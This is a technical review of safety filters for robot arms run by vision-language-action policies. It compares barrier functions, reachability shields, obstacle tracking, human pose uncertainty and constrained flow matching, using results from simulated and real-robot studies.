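| Position | The camera places the hand 2 cm too far away | 2 cm |
| Shape | The fitted model of the hand ends 3 cm short of the fingertips | 3 cm |
| Delay | The estimate is 100 ms old and the hand moves at 1.6 m/s | 16 cm |
| Missed detection | The detector doesn't recognise a gloved hand | No margin is enough |
| Identity | The filter guards a milk carton and ignores the hand | No margin is enough |

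The first three errors add up to 21 cm. The designer has to add their worst cases because all three can occur at once. In the separation formula, the delay belongs in the reaction time, so that the formula also counts the distance the robot travels during the delay. The other two errors belong in the margin C. Missed detections and mistaken identities require a second sensor of another kind, or a default that treats anything unidentified as an obstacle.

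The arm's own position is also uncertain. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, tested a filter on a remote-controlled humanoid. The filter kept the tool's commanded position at least 50.00 mm from an off-limits switch. The real tool lagged behind its commands and came as close as 49.04 mm, so the lag used up less than 1 mm of the margin.

### Barriers that allow for measurement error

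A wrong position also gives the filter a wrong direction to the hand, which a fixed margin does not fully cover. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, account for both. If the filter sets the arm's velocity u directly and the hand is stationary, their condition becomes

∇h · u ≥ −α(h − ε) + εL‖u‖.

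Here the filter calculates h and ∇h from the estimated position, ε is the largest possible position error, and L is how quickly the direction to the hand changes as the estimate shifts. The term h − ε moves the boundary outwards by ε. The last term makes the filter more cautious at higher speeds, because motion that looks sideways may be partly towards the hand.

For example, if the hand is modelled as a point about 50 cm away, L is about 2 per metre. A position error of 5 cm can then turn the direction by about 0.1 radians, so up to a tenth of the arm's sideways speed may be moving it towards the hand. With α = 10 per second and an estimated clearance of 8 cm, the ordinary rule lets the arm approach at up to 0.8 m/s, and the robust rule at up to 0.27 m/s. The term ‖u‖ turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is still convex and fast enough to solve while the robot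 runs.

The condition also limits how much error the filter can tolerate. A velocity can satisfy it only if ε is smaller than at least one of h and 1/L, where 1/L is 50 cm in this example. If the error is larger than 1/L and there is too little clearance to stand still, the hand could be on either side of the arm, so no direction is provably safe. Dean and colleagues halve the permitted error to guarantee in advance that a solution exists for every true position.

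For learned perception, they connect this limit to the training data. They assume that the error in a given state is at most

Kγ + σ/√N,

where N is the number of training examples within a distance γ of that state, σ reflects the noise in their labels, and K reflects how much the true answer can vary between neighbouring examples. To keep the error below a permitted value e, the developer needs N > σ²/(e − Kγ)². If σ is 10 cm and Kγ is 1 cm, an error limit of 5 cm requires seven nearby examples, but a limit of 2 cm requires more than 100. Developers should therefore collect the most images where the filter can tolerate the least error, which in this example is at the edge of the keep-out region. The bound applies to certain simple regression methods. For neural networks, developers usually know only the average error, which says little about the worst image.

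The researchers tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits, using a model trained on 800 camera images. An ordinary barrier let the Segway leave the safe set. From the same starting state, the robust barrier kept it inside, even though the largest estimation error, 0.201, slightly exceeded the filter's assumed bound of 0.2.

### Guarding the forearm and following the hazard

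AEGIS guards only the gripper and locates the obstacle once, at the start. Agarwal and Raghunathan keep its method of naming and measuring the obstacle, but guard more of the arm and update the obstacle's position. Three overlapping ellipsoids cover the forearm and two cover the wrist and gripper, each with its own constraint in the quadratic program. The elbow and upper arm remain unguarded. The VLA commands only the gripper, so the filter must predict how each link will move in response, but the joint controller may move the links differently.

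The filter follows the obstacle using optical flow, which tracks small patches of an image from one frame to the next. It selects a grid of pixels near the obstacle's centre, discards those whose depth doesn't match, and takes the median shift of the rest. It converts this shift into a position by assuming the obstacle stays at the same height. The ellipsoid keeps its initial size and orientation. If the shift is implausibly large or the patch no longer looks the same, the filter keeps the last position and searches nearby.

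These assumptions suit a carton sliding across a table. A hand rises, turns and opens, so its shape and height would soon be wrong.

The researchers tested the filter in simulation on π0.5 with six kinds of obstacle motion, running 624 episodes for each. An episode counts as a collision if the robot displaces the obstacle by more than 1 mm from where the simulation would otherwise have put it. All figures are percentages of episodes:

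| Obstacle motion | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Safe success, no filter | Safe success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 83.49 | 21.15 | 14.74 | 52.40 |
| Circle of 25 mm radius | 78.85 | 33.65 | 18.59 | 48.72 |
| Back and forth over 300 mm | 59.62 | 36.54 | 37.18 | 51.92 |
| One way, 50 mm | 72.76 | 25.32 | 23.88 | 44.07 |
| One way, 150 mm | 53.04 | 24.52 | 39.58 | 49.04 |
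| One way, 300 mm | 45.99 | 22.44 | 42.15 | 56.41 |
| Mean | 65.62 | 27.27 | 29.35 | 50.43 |

The filter performed worst with obstacles that kept moving. On the same episodes, AEGIS averaged a 35.74% collision rate and a 44.90% safe success rate. Its difference from the filter was statistically significant for collisions but not for safe success.

Guarding the forearm and wrist as well as the gripper reduced collisions with stationary obstacles from 31.31% to 25.19%. But the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the obstacle and still failed the task rose from 1.50% with the unfiltered policy to 21.94%.

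#### Where the protection is lost

The researchers then replaced parts of the perception system with exact information from the simulator, using the 300 mm one-way motion:

| Information available to the filter | Collisions | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% | 42.15% |
| Position fixed at the start | 30.29% | 45.51% |
| Repeated detection | 30.13% | 45.83% |
| Optical flow (the full system) | 22.44% | 56.41% |
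| Estimated shape, true motion | 20.19% | 60.90% |
| Exact shape, true motion | 18.43% | 60.10% |

Tracking the obstacle removes most of the loss caused by treating its position as fixed. But even with perfect information, the arm collided in 18.43% of episodes, so better cameras alone would not have prevented most of the remaining collisions. These probably happened partly because the filter doesn't guard the upper arm, only approximates the links' motion, has no term for the obstacle's speed, and lets the original action through when its optimization problem has no solution.

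Repeating the detection helped so little because the system accepted a new position only if it was within 50 mm of the last one, so it often rejected correct detections after the obstacle had moved farther. With a stationary obstacle, repeated detection raised collisions by 8.81 percentage points compared with a single detection, because the fitted shape changed from frame to frame.

The researchers also measured how much misplacement the filter could tolerate. Shifting the ellipsoid by 25 mm preserved 92.0% of the reduction in collisions, and shifting it by 50 mm preserved 72.6%. When the obstacle instead moved away from a fixed ellipsoid, the filter preserved 82.1% of the reduction at 25 mm and only 27.6% at 50 mm. The ellipsoid therefore needs to track the obstacle, even when the initial fit is good.

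Updating the obstacles' positions once a second worked about as well as updating them 20 times a second, but the obstacles moved at only 5 cm/s. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 5 cm in about 31 ms, roughly the time between two frames of an ordinary camera. At the system's normal rate of four updates a second, the hand could move 40 cm before the filter received its new position.

In six of the 624 episodes, the vision-language model chose a plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded another object. The overall collision rate was 22.44%, the same as when the researchers supplied the correct name. The errors therefore don't show up in the average, but six would be far too many if the unguarded object were a hand.

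A small trial on a real SO-101 arm gave similar results. While someone carried a bottle or box across its path, the arm touched the object in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. The trial measured contact with the carried object and did not test whether the filter protects the person carrying it.

### Treating everything except the target as an obstacle

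A filter that can identify the object the robot is supposed to touch can treat every other object as an obstacle, without having to name the hazard. *Your Model Already Knows* identifies this target from the VLA's attention. The researchers recorded every attention head in π0.5 during four episodes and chose the one that concentrated most on the object the task called for. At run time, the filter adds up that head's attention on each object over several recent frames and divides by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. The filter takes the highest-scoring object as the target if its lead is large enough. Otherwise it treats every object as an obstacle, including the real target.

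This is a better default than guarding a single named object, because uncertainty makes the robot more cautious. A segmentation model, which outlines each object in the image, also updates the objects' positions at every step. The whole process takes 49.3 ms, barely within the 50 ms available at 20 steps a second. Reading the attention takes 0.8 ms of that.

In simulated scenes with moving obstacles, the attention-based filter collided in 27% of episodes on average, and in 14 to 34% depending on the group of tasks. The simplified AEGIS averaged 71%, hardly better than the unfiltered policy's 76%. The obstacles moved for only 1.5 seconds, and more slowly than the arm. With stationary obstacles, the filter did somewhat worse than the simplified AEGIS, at 27% against 21%, though the simplified AEGIS had the obstacles' exact outlines.

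The approach may not detect a person's forearm as an obstacle, because its segmentation model was trained to outline objects that the robot can manipulate. The barrier also covers only the gripper, and the researchers report occasional collisions involving the robot's elbow and upper arm.

#### When the map is out of date

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of an outdated map in simulation. Their humanoid had to press a button on a panel without touching the buttons beside it. They moved the panel but didn't update the filter's map. The robot still pressed the button after the panel shifted by 30 mm, but never did after it rotated by 5°. It made no forbidden contact in either case.

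That is the safer way to fail, but two runs are too few to show that an old map always fails this way. The filter kept the hand 60 mm from the neighbouring buttons, twice the distance the panel had shifted, which may explain the first result. An old map can also leave a real obstacle outside every keep-out region, as the experiments with moving obstacles show.

Once, during their tests on the real robot, the tool moved past the edge of a mapped box into a position that the filter's geometry check could not handle. The arm held still for 61 seconds until the operator intervened, because the hold had no time limit.

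### Locating people

Most of these systems model an obstacle as one rigid shape. A person has many moving parts, so a filter that protects people usually tracks points such as the wrists, elbows and shoulders (a skeleton) and surrounds each body part with a sphere or capsule. The difficulty is choosing a radius large enough to contain the real body.

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) calculate the radius by conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a bound. Two cameras locate the joints, and a neural network predicts their future positions and its own uncertainty. The researchers then take recordings not used to train the network and divide each actual error by the predicted uncertainty to get a score. For a failure probability p and n recordings, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and choose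 the one at position (1 − p)(n + 1), rounded up. The radius is that score multiplied by the network's current uncertainty.

With 999 recordings and p = 1%, for example, the rule selects the 990th smallest score. If that score is 4 and the network reports an uncertainty of 1.5 cm for the wrist, the sphere has a radius of 6 cm. Very small failure probabilities require many recordings, at least 99,999 for p = 0.001%.

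The resulting regions, which are inputs to a reachability shield, had 7.6 times less volume than regions based on the approach speeds in ISO 13855. For a sphere, that means about half the radius, so the arm can keep working much closer to the person.

The guarantee holds only if new movements resemble the recorded ones. When a monitor detects unfamiliar images or movements, the system continues with its previous prediction. This reduced interruptions on the real robot by 24%, but the robot briefly relies on a forecast instead of a new observation. The method assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, so it doesn't yet cover a second person who walks up to the table.

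Thumm and colleagues estimate, with 99.999% confidence, that the probability of a dangerous failure is at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is just below the limit of 10⁻⁶ for performance level d, the reliability class that collaborative robots commonly need. They call meeting this limit necessary but not sufficient. Their figure assumes that a person spends only 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If the risk grows in proportion to exposure, the bound for someone at the table for the full hour would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 25 times the limit.

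#### Occlusion

When the filters above lose track of an obstacle, they keep it at its last known position, which is reasonable for a bottle but not for a hand. A hand that disappears behind a box could be 80 cm away after half a second. The keep-out region should therefore grow at the assumed human speed until the tracker detects the hand again. The filter should also treat as occupied any hidden space that a hand could have reached undetected. These rules will often stop the robot, so adding a second camera on the other side of the table may help more than improving the network.

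*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes how occlusion and surrounding equipment also make laser scanners' distance measurements less reliable in tight workspaces. Its system instead uses a learned model to find regions of possible collision in three-dimensional point clouds, then selects normal speed, reduced speed or a stop. This handles clutter better, but the robot may not stop if the model misses a possible collision.

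#### Safety-rated sensors

A safety-rated sensor monitors itself for faults, and its manufacturer can state how often it is likely to fail dangerously. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) used one such sensor, a light curtain, to guard the open side of a humanoid's 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A safety controller triggers a stop when anything crosses the curtain. The robot also has its own laser-based obstacle stop, but the researchers excluded it from their safety case because they had not established its reliability, how many of its own faults it detects, or whether it is independent of the rest of the robot.

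A light curtain detects that something has crossed a line but not where a hand is. It would be of little use at the block-sorting table, where the person is always inside the protected area. Safety-rated radars and 3D cameras can monitor a volume, but they generally report only that something is in a zone, not the position of each finger.

For a shared table, it seems most sensible to back a skeleton tracker with a safety-rated sensor, much as Parma and colleagues did with radar. The tracker lets the arm work close to the person, and the sensor limits the arm's speed or stops it if their readings conflict. The designer still has to choose zones that a seated person doesn't constantly trigger, and anything finer than those zones depends on the tracker.

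### Vision-language models as monitors

A simpler method would be to show the camera images to a general vision-language model and ask whether the robot is about to hit someone. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested this in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* with TouchSafeBench, a set of 2,940 simulated episodes in which a mobile robot and a person share a home. The model had to decide whether the robot in each short clip was safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In a second task, it had to warn of a collision before it happened.

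The researchers scored the answers by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes. The F1 score for a class combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real events that the model detects. The best model reached 56.2% on the current state and 51.2% on early warning, compared with 74.1% and 75.3% for a human expert.

The models both missed collisions and raised false alarms. They recognised only 57% of imminent collisions with a person, averaged over models and types of input. When a person was close but no collision followed, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised an alarm in at least 70% of clips, even with every camera view, compared with 22% for the human. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google trained for robotics, raised fewer false alarms but was no better overall. The models did worst at detecting that the robot was touching furniture or walls, with an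 average accuracy of 21%.

Adding depth images to the colour images barely raised GPT-5.5's score on the current state, from 50.9% to 51.4%, and using depth images alone lowered it to 38.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models not relating the depth values to the robot's body and its camera's position.

The most relevant test for a keep-out distance used real recordings of people walking near a robot. GPT-5.5 had to decide whether a person was within 1 metre and was right 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Its answers almost always agreed with its own distance estimates, but those estimates correlated only weakly with the true distances (r = 0.24), so its errors came mostly from misjudging distance, not from misapplying the 1-metre rule.

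The human score comes from one person, who also made many mistakes. That person's score on the current state rose from 58.3% to 74.1% with additional camera views, so some of the failures reflect what the cameras could see, although practice may explain part of the gain. Newer models may do better, but a monitor also has to be fast. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's system, the vision-language model took 1.15 seconds just to name the hazard, long enough for a person to walk 1.8 metres.

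A vision-language model should therefore not control when the robot stops. It can add objects to the filter's keep-out list or request a lower speed when a scene looks risky, because a mistake there only causes delay. It should not be able to remove a person from that list or override a distance sensor.

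## Correcting the robot without driving it into unfamiliar states

A policy trained by imitation is only reliable in states that resemble its demonstrations, and a filter that pushes the arm aside can move it into states that don't. Suppose everyone who demonstrated a block-sorting task carried the blocks about 10 cm above the table. When a hand gets in the way, a barrier filter lifts the arm over it to a height of 35 cm. This protects the hand, but the wrist camera now views the trays from a height that appears in none of the demonstrations, so the next action chunk may be useless. If that chunk moves the arm toward the hand again, the filter pushes it away again, and the arm drifts farther from the demonstrated states.

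*VLSA* reports that in simulated tests of AEGIS, the barrier filter for VLAs, the filter sometimes steered the gripper around the obstacle to heights that are rare in the training data. The policy then behaved erratically and never got back to its target. This hurt long tasks most. With full motion, AEGIS lowered success on them from 54.3% to 46.3%, although it raised the average over all tasks.

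Huang and colleagues distinguish two distributions of states. Training minimises the policy's error over p₀, the states in the demonstrations. Once a filter runs, the robot visits a different distribution, p_S, and whether it finishes the task depends on the policy's error over p_S. Better cameras make the filter's corrections more accurate, but they don't make the resulting states more familiar to the policy.

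### Braking along the intended path

A filter that changes only the arm's speed can keep the arm in familiar states. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter, path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), a reachability shield whose verified stopping motion follows the policy's path.

#### Reachable sets and the verified stop

The reachable set of a hand at time t contains every state the hand could be in by then. Formally,

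R(t) = { χ(t; x₀, u) : x₀ ∈ X₀, u(s) ∈ U for all s up to t },

where X₀ holds the starting states consistent with the latest measurement, U holds the inputs that the assumed limits on human motion allow, and χ is the state that results. The shield also computes the space the arm could occupy. This is much smaller, because the arm follows a known plan with a small tracking error.

For example, suppose a camera locates a hand to within 2 cm, the measurement is 50 ms old, and the hand moves at 1.6 m/s at most. After another t seconds, the hand must be inside a sphere of radius

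2 cm + 1.6 m/s × (0.05 s + t).

Every millisecond in this example, the shield builds a monitored trajectory: one more step of the intended motion, followed by a complete stop. If the arm moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², stopping takes 0.1 s and 2.5 cm. By the time the arm stops, the sphere around the hand has grown to a radius of 26 cm. An arm heading straight for the hand may therefore take the next step only if it is at least 29 cm from the hand's measured position. An arm moving directly away at the same speed needs only 24 cm, because the shield checks the actual path instead of assuming a head-on approach. These distances rule out contact while the arm moves. To enforce the 50 cm rule as well, the designer would add 50 cm to the sphere's radius.

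The safety proof is an induction over these steps. The arm starts at rest in a permitted state, so it has a safe stop at the beginning. Now suppose it holds a verified stop at some later step, and the shield checks the next monitored trajectory:

- If the check succeeds, the arm takes the step. It now holds the stop at the end of the new trajectory, which the shield has just verified.
- If the check fails, the arm follows the stop it already holds. That stop is still valid, because the earlier check covered every movement the person could make until the arm came to rest.

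Either way, the arm still has a verified stop available at the next step, and so at every step. When the hand withdraws, the shield can verify a recovery motion that speeds the arm up again along the same path. The proof doesn't depend on the policy's output, so the stop remains valid even if a nonsensical action chunk ruins the task.

#### Turning a chunk into a path

Earlier reachability shields accepted a single target position at which the arm had to come to rest. With an action chunk, the arm would have to stop at every action or skip some of them. PACS instead converts the next few actions into joint positions q̂₀, …, q̂_h and computes the fastest smooth trajectory through all of them:

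minimise t_h subject to q(t_k) = q̂_k for every k,

with limits on joint position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This takes about 5 ms per chunk. Each safety check takes 0.20 ms, so the shield can run 1,000 times a second and use new hand positions while the policy's own images grow old. In the physical tests, the policy produced a new chunk about every 0.2 s.

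Braking changes when the arm reaches each pose, but not which poses it reaches. A slowed arm could still look unfamiliar to a policy that takes joint speeds as input, so the researchers gave the policies on their physical robot only camera images and joint angles.

#### Energy limits for tasks with contact

A rule against all contact would make some tasks impossible, such as taking a block from someone's hand. For these tasks, PACS lets the arm touch the person while moving, provided its kinetic energy stays below a threshold:

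| Possible contact | Energy limit | Speed at an effective mass of 3 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move away | 0.265 J | 42 cm/s |
| Hand, clamped against something | 0.014 J | 10 cm/s |
| Eye, free to move away | 0.001 J | 2.6 cm/s |

The speeds follow from v = √(2E/m), and the 3 kg mass is only an example. The shield must account for whether a hand could be clamped, because the permitted energy is then only about a nineteenth as high. Like the force limits, the safe energy also depends on what the gripper holds.

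#### What PACS achieved

The three simulated tasks were lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. They involved no people. A sphere moved over the table in fixed patterns, and each method had 100 attempts per task. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Method | Cube | Can | Nut | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no safety mechanism | 100 | 99 | 74 | 91 |
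| PACS controller with the shield switched off | 92 | 83 | 34 | 70 |
| Barrier filter | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shield handling one action at a time, no contact | 97 | 26 | 0 | 41 |
| PACS, no contact | 97 | 80 | 30 | 69 |
| PACS, limited contact energy | 93 | 85 | 38 | 72 |

Braking barely reduced performance, since PACS did about as well as its own controller with the shield off. But that controller did 21 percentage points worse than the original one. Römer and colleagues attribute most of the loss on the nut task to small errors in converting gripper positions to joint positions, so a team that adopts such a shield should test the conversion separately. The barrier filter's 4% is so low that its settings may be partly responsible, so the physical comparison is better evidence.

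For the physical tests, the researchers used a Franka FR3 arm. In the sorting task, which is close to this report's example, the robot put red blocks into a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. In the second task it took blocks from a moving hand, and in the third it put a fork into a mouth. The mouth was a hole in a printed face for the scored trials, and the researchers tried the task with a real person only as a demonstration. Each row below covers 30 attempts without the filter and 30 with it:

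| Task | Policy | Success, no filter | Success, PACS | Time in an unsafe state, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover | Diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover | SmolVLA, a small VLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding | Diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |
| Mean | | 79% | 80% | 56% |

The researchers recorded no violations with PACS, while every attempt without it included at least one. A violation in these tests means that the arm's reachable space overlapped the person's while the arm had too much energy, not that the arm hit someone. PACS is designed to prevent this same condition, so the result shows that the shield worked as designed on real hardware, but doesn't independently test whether the assumed limits on human motion were right. The evidence for VLAs is also thin, because SmolVLA struggled with sorting and feeding and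 so took part only in the handover.

On the sorting task, a barrier filter succeeded in 13 of 30 attempts (43%), compared with 24 of 30 (80%) for PACS. The gap is too large to attribute to chance. Plots of the gripper's path show that the barrier filter pushed the arm into areas the demonstrations didn't cover, while PACS kept it within the covered areas. When the policy recovered, it usually took a few seconds.

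#### What the guarantee assumes, and where braking fails

The induction holds only if the person stays within the assumed speed and acceleration limits, the system measures the person's position with a known maximum error and delay, and the arm follows its planned trajectory closely enough, including during the stop. If the designer shrinks the reachable sets by conformal prediction, people must also move as they did in the recordings.

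Braking also can't steer the arm around an obstacle. If a carton stands between the gripper and the tray, the arm stops in front of it and waits indefinitely. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work. The arm would also get stuck if someone's hand rested on the next red block. PACS doesn't move the arm away from a person who walks towards it, so a rule that requires 50 cm of clearance at all times would also need a way to make the arm retreat.

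### Putting the constraint inside action generation

The arm has to leave its usual path to get around a fixed obstacle. Applying the constraint while the policy is still generating the action chunk can make this detour less disruptive, because the network can adapt the rest of the movement.

#### How a barrier changes each refinement step

English and colleagues add a correction to each step of flow matching. Their policy, π0.5, produces ten actions in ten refinement steps, and each step now works as follows:

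1. The network predicts a velocity v for the unfinished chunk A, and the chunk moves a tenth of the way: A ← A + v/10.
2. The method adds up the actions to predict the gripper's position after each one: p_i = p₀ + Δt(a₁ + … + a_i).
3. It computes the clearance B_i at each position, which is the distance to the obstacle minus a margin of 1 cm.
4. It checks that B_i ≥ (1 − γ)B_{i−1} for all ten actions, with γ = 0.9.
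5. If the check fails, a solver finds the smallest change δ to the chunk that satisfies all ten conditions, and the method adds δ to A.
6. The next refinement step starts from the corrected chunk.

With γ = 0.9, the clearance may shrink by 90% from one action to the next, for example from 10 cm to 1 cm. AEGIS, with α = 10 and 20 steps a second, allows a reduction of only about 50%. The γ = 0.9 rule is quite lenient, so any advantage must come mostly from looking ahead.

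Suppose the eighth predicted position needs to shift 4 cm to the side. A filter that checks only the next action may make the whole correction at the last moment. But the eighth position depends on the sum of the first eight actions, so the smallest correction shifts each action by 0.5 cm. The sum of squared changes is then 8 × 0.5² = 2, compared with 4² = 16 for a single 4 cm correction. The arm veers earlier and more gently, which is more like what a human demonstrator would do.

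Other methods apply the barrier rule to the generation process itself. *SafeDiffuser* did this for diffusion, and *Safe Flow Matching* (2025) did it for flow matching, with tests on a planar robot and a seven-jointed arm. Let b(A) be the smallest clearance along the unfinished chunk, and let τ measure progress from noise to finished chunk. The basic rule is

db/dτ ≥ −αb.

The initial noise usually describes a movement through the obstacle, so b starts below zero. The rule guarantees only that b approaches zero exponentially, so b may still be negative when generation ends. With b = −20 cm at the start and α = 5, the guarantee at τ = 1 is b ≥ −20 × e⁻⁵ = −0.13 cm, which still allows a collision. *SafeDiffuser* therefore uses a finite-time version of the condition, which makes the chunk safe before generation ends.

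A minimum also has sharp corners where the solver needs a gradient. *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching*, a project that adds barriers to the π0 model, uses a smooth substitute known as log-sum-exp. Its standard form is

b = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κB_i).

This value never exceeds the true minimum and lies at most ln(n)/κ below it for n actions. With 50 actions and κ = 200 per metre, it underestimates the clearance by at most 2 cm. A larger κ wastes less space but brings back the sharp corners. The same optimisation can cap joint speeds and penalise jerky changes between actions.

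#### Results on objects and virtual walls

On SafeLIBERO, English and colleagues' method avoided collisions in 82.81% of episodes and completed the task in 81.62%. AEGIS avoided collisions in 77.85% and completed the task in 68.13%. The largest difference was on long tasks, where English and colleagues' method succeeded in 76.75% of episodes and AEGIS in 43.75%. This fits the idea that repeated corrections from outside the policy gradually push it into unfamiliar states.

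However, the comparison favours the new method in two ways. The new method took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras. It also seems to have had more time. *VLSA* ended long tasks after 550 steps and all others after 300, but English and colleagues report average durations of up to 581 steps for the long tasks and 484 for the shorter ones, which would be impossible under those limits. Some of the new method's extra successes may have come after the step limit that applied to AEGIS.

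The method also models only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things. It fell furthest behind AEGIS in a scene where 46% of its episodes were free of collisions, compared with 78% for AEGIS. English and colleagues suspect that their simple shape model underestimated the clearance needed there.

The evidence from real hardware comes from the barrier-enhanced π0 project, which ran more than 150 trials on a small SO-101 arm:

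| Method | Trials without a violation | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 15.0% | 75.0% |
| π0 with an external barrier filter | 68.18% | 68.18% |
| π0 with the barrier inside generation | 100.0% | 77.41% |

This result is encouraging because both filters ran on the same model and arm. But the protected regions were a virtual plane that the gripper must not cross and a virtual sphere that the robot must stay out of. Their shapes were known exactly, and nobody reached into the workspace.

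#### Whether the guarantee reaches the robot

The barrier-enhanced π0 project guarantees forward invariance "in the denoising time", meaning that once the unfinished chunk satisfies the barrier, it continues to satisfy it for the remaining refinement steps. Denoising time, τ, ends when the chunk is complete. The robot then carries out the chunk in ordinary time, and the guarantee covers its movement only if several further conditions hold.

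First, the proof treats refinement as continuous, but the computer performs it in about ten steps. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026), which uses a similar correction to join each chunk smoothly to the previous one, acknowledges this by describing its result as a property of an idealised continuous process, not a formal invariance guarantee. English and colleagues' method depends less on this idealisation because it checks the chunk again after the final refinement step. If the solver succeeds, the finished chunk satisfies the conditions at all ten predicted positions, though not necessarily between them.

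Second, the arm has to move as predicted. English and colleagues assume that the gripper follows each commanded velocity exactly, with no lag from the motors.

The third condition, that the obstacle stays where it was, means these methods can't be relied on near people. A chunk of ten actions at 20 steps a second lasts half a second, during which a hand at 1.6 m/s can move 80 cm. The generator could avoid every position the hand might reach in that time, but at a shared table this would leave almost no room to work. A shield that checks every millisecond can let the arm get much closer, because it only has to allow for how far the hand could move while the arm stops.

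*SafeFlowMPC* addresses this by combining flow matching with an optimiser that keeps running while the robot moves. Its safety guarantee is meant to hold at all times, and its tests on a KUKA arm included handing objects to and from a person. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) uses a simpler method that applies a barrier to the whole chunk after generation. This method still looks ahead and doesn't need access to the decoder, but the network can't adapt to the correction, and the filter acts only when a new chunk arrives. The filter also includes a slack variable, so the constraint is soft.

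#### What it costs

Each of English and colleagues' corrections takes less than a millisecond, and correcting a whole chunk takes under 10 ms, a small fraction of the time a VLA needs to generate the chunk. Planners that generate a complete route are far slower. In a maze test in *AegisFlow* (2026), an unrelated method despite its name, *SafeDiffuser* took 4.78 s per plan and *AegisFlow* took 44.15 s. Römer and colleagues criticise constrained generation as too slow for real-time use on complex robots, which is fair for such planners but not for a ten-action chunk with a few simple obstacles.

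Corrections can also damage the chunk. According to *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Generation with Execution*, repeatedly forcing noisy, half-finished trajectories to be safe shifts them away from what the network learned to refine. A method meant to prevent distribution shift can therefore cause it inside the generator. In *SafeFlowMatcher*, Yang, Jang and Han (2026) found that constraining every intermediate sample can distort paths or trap them near an obstacle. Their planner works in two phases and certifies only the path the robot will execute. It took 4.21 s in the same maze test, which is not much faster than *SafeDiffuser*.

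### Returning to the path, or widening the demonstrations

A filter outside the policy can also do less damage if it brings the arm back afterwards. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the action chunk as a path to follow. Their filter measures the error e between the gripper's actual pose and its planned one, combines it into V = ½eᵀWe, where W sets the weight of each component, and asks for

dV/dt ≤ −γV + δ.

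Without the slack δ, this condition would make the error shrink exponentially, so the arm tends to rejoin the planned movement after a detour. The slack applies only to this condition, so the barrier remains a hard constraint. A filter that corrects each action separately leaves the arm displaced, and the displacements add up. On SafeLIBERO, the path-following filter raised collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2%, with higher task success than the policy alone. It also protects the whole arm and any object it holds, so path-following accounts for only part of the improvement.

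Huang and colleagues still run the robot with a barrier filter, but they change the training data so that the places the filter pushes it to are more familiar. They keep the number of demonstrations fixed and use some of them to show other ways of doing the same task, such as curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right. In a second version, the demonstrators pass a real obstacle above, to the left and to the right.

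Their argument uses the total variation distance, TV(q, r) = ∫|q(s) − r(s)| ds, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. If a fraction β of the demonstrations comes from the new distribution p_ν, the triangle inequality gives

TV(p_mix, p_S) ≤ (1 − β) TV(p₀, p_S) + β TV(p_ν, p_S).

For example, suppose half of the data is usual demonstrations, at a distance of 1.6 from the filtered robot's states, and half is varied ones, at a distance of 1.0. The mixture is then at most 1.3 away. If the varied demonstrations are closer than the usual ones, the mixture is too. A developer can't check this condition in advance, because p_S is unknown until the robot runs. The proof also treats p_S as fixed, although retraining the policy changes where the robot goes.

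On a real Franka arm with objects blocking its usual path, the method raised the rate of safe success from 0% with ordinary policies to as much as 90%. It takes little effort and works with any filter. It might also help a braking shield, because a generative policy samples a new action chunk each time. An arm stopped in front of a person's hand could therefore find a way around it, but only if the demonstrations included one. Nobody seems to have tested the method with a braking shield.

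### Why a filter helped in one test and hurt in another

AEGIS raised task success on SafeLIBERO by about 17 percentage points, while the barrier filter in the sorting test lowered success from 77% to 43%. Both used the same kind of rule, but the tests differed mainly in how a collision affected the task.

In SafeLIBERO, a toppled obstacle often hid the target, and the AEGIS filter helped most where collisions had been ruining the task. In two of the 32 scenes, it raised the policy's success rate from 6% to 92% and from 0% to 74%. These two scenes account for 5 points of the 17-point average gain. In the five scenes where the policy alone succeeded at least 80% of the time, AEGIS added only 6 points on average.

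In the sorting test, violations did not make the robot fail its task. When the arm came too close to a hand, the person took a green block and withdrew, and the robot carried on. The filter's interventions could therefore only reduce success. Much of this conflict between safety and success disappears if the measure is safe success, which counts only tasks completed without a violation. The unfiltered sorting policy scored 0% on that measure, so even a filter with 43% may be an improvement.

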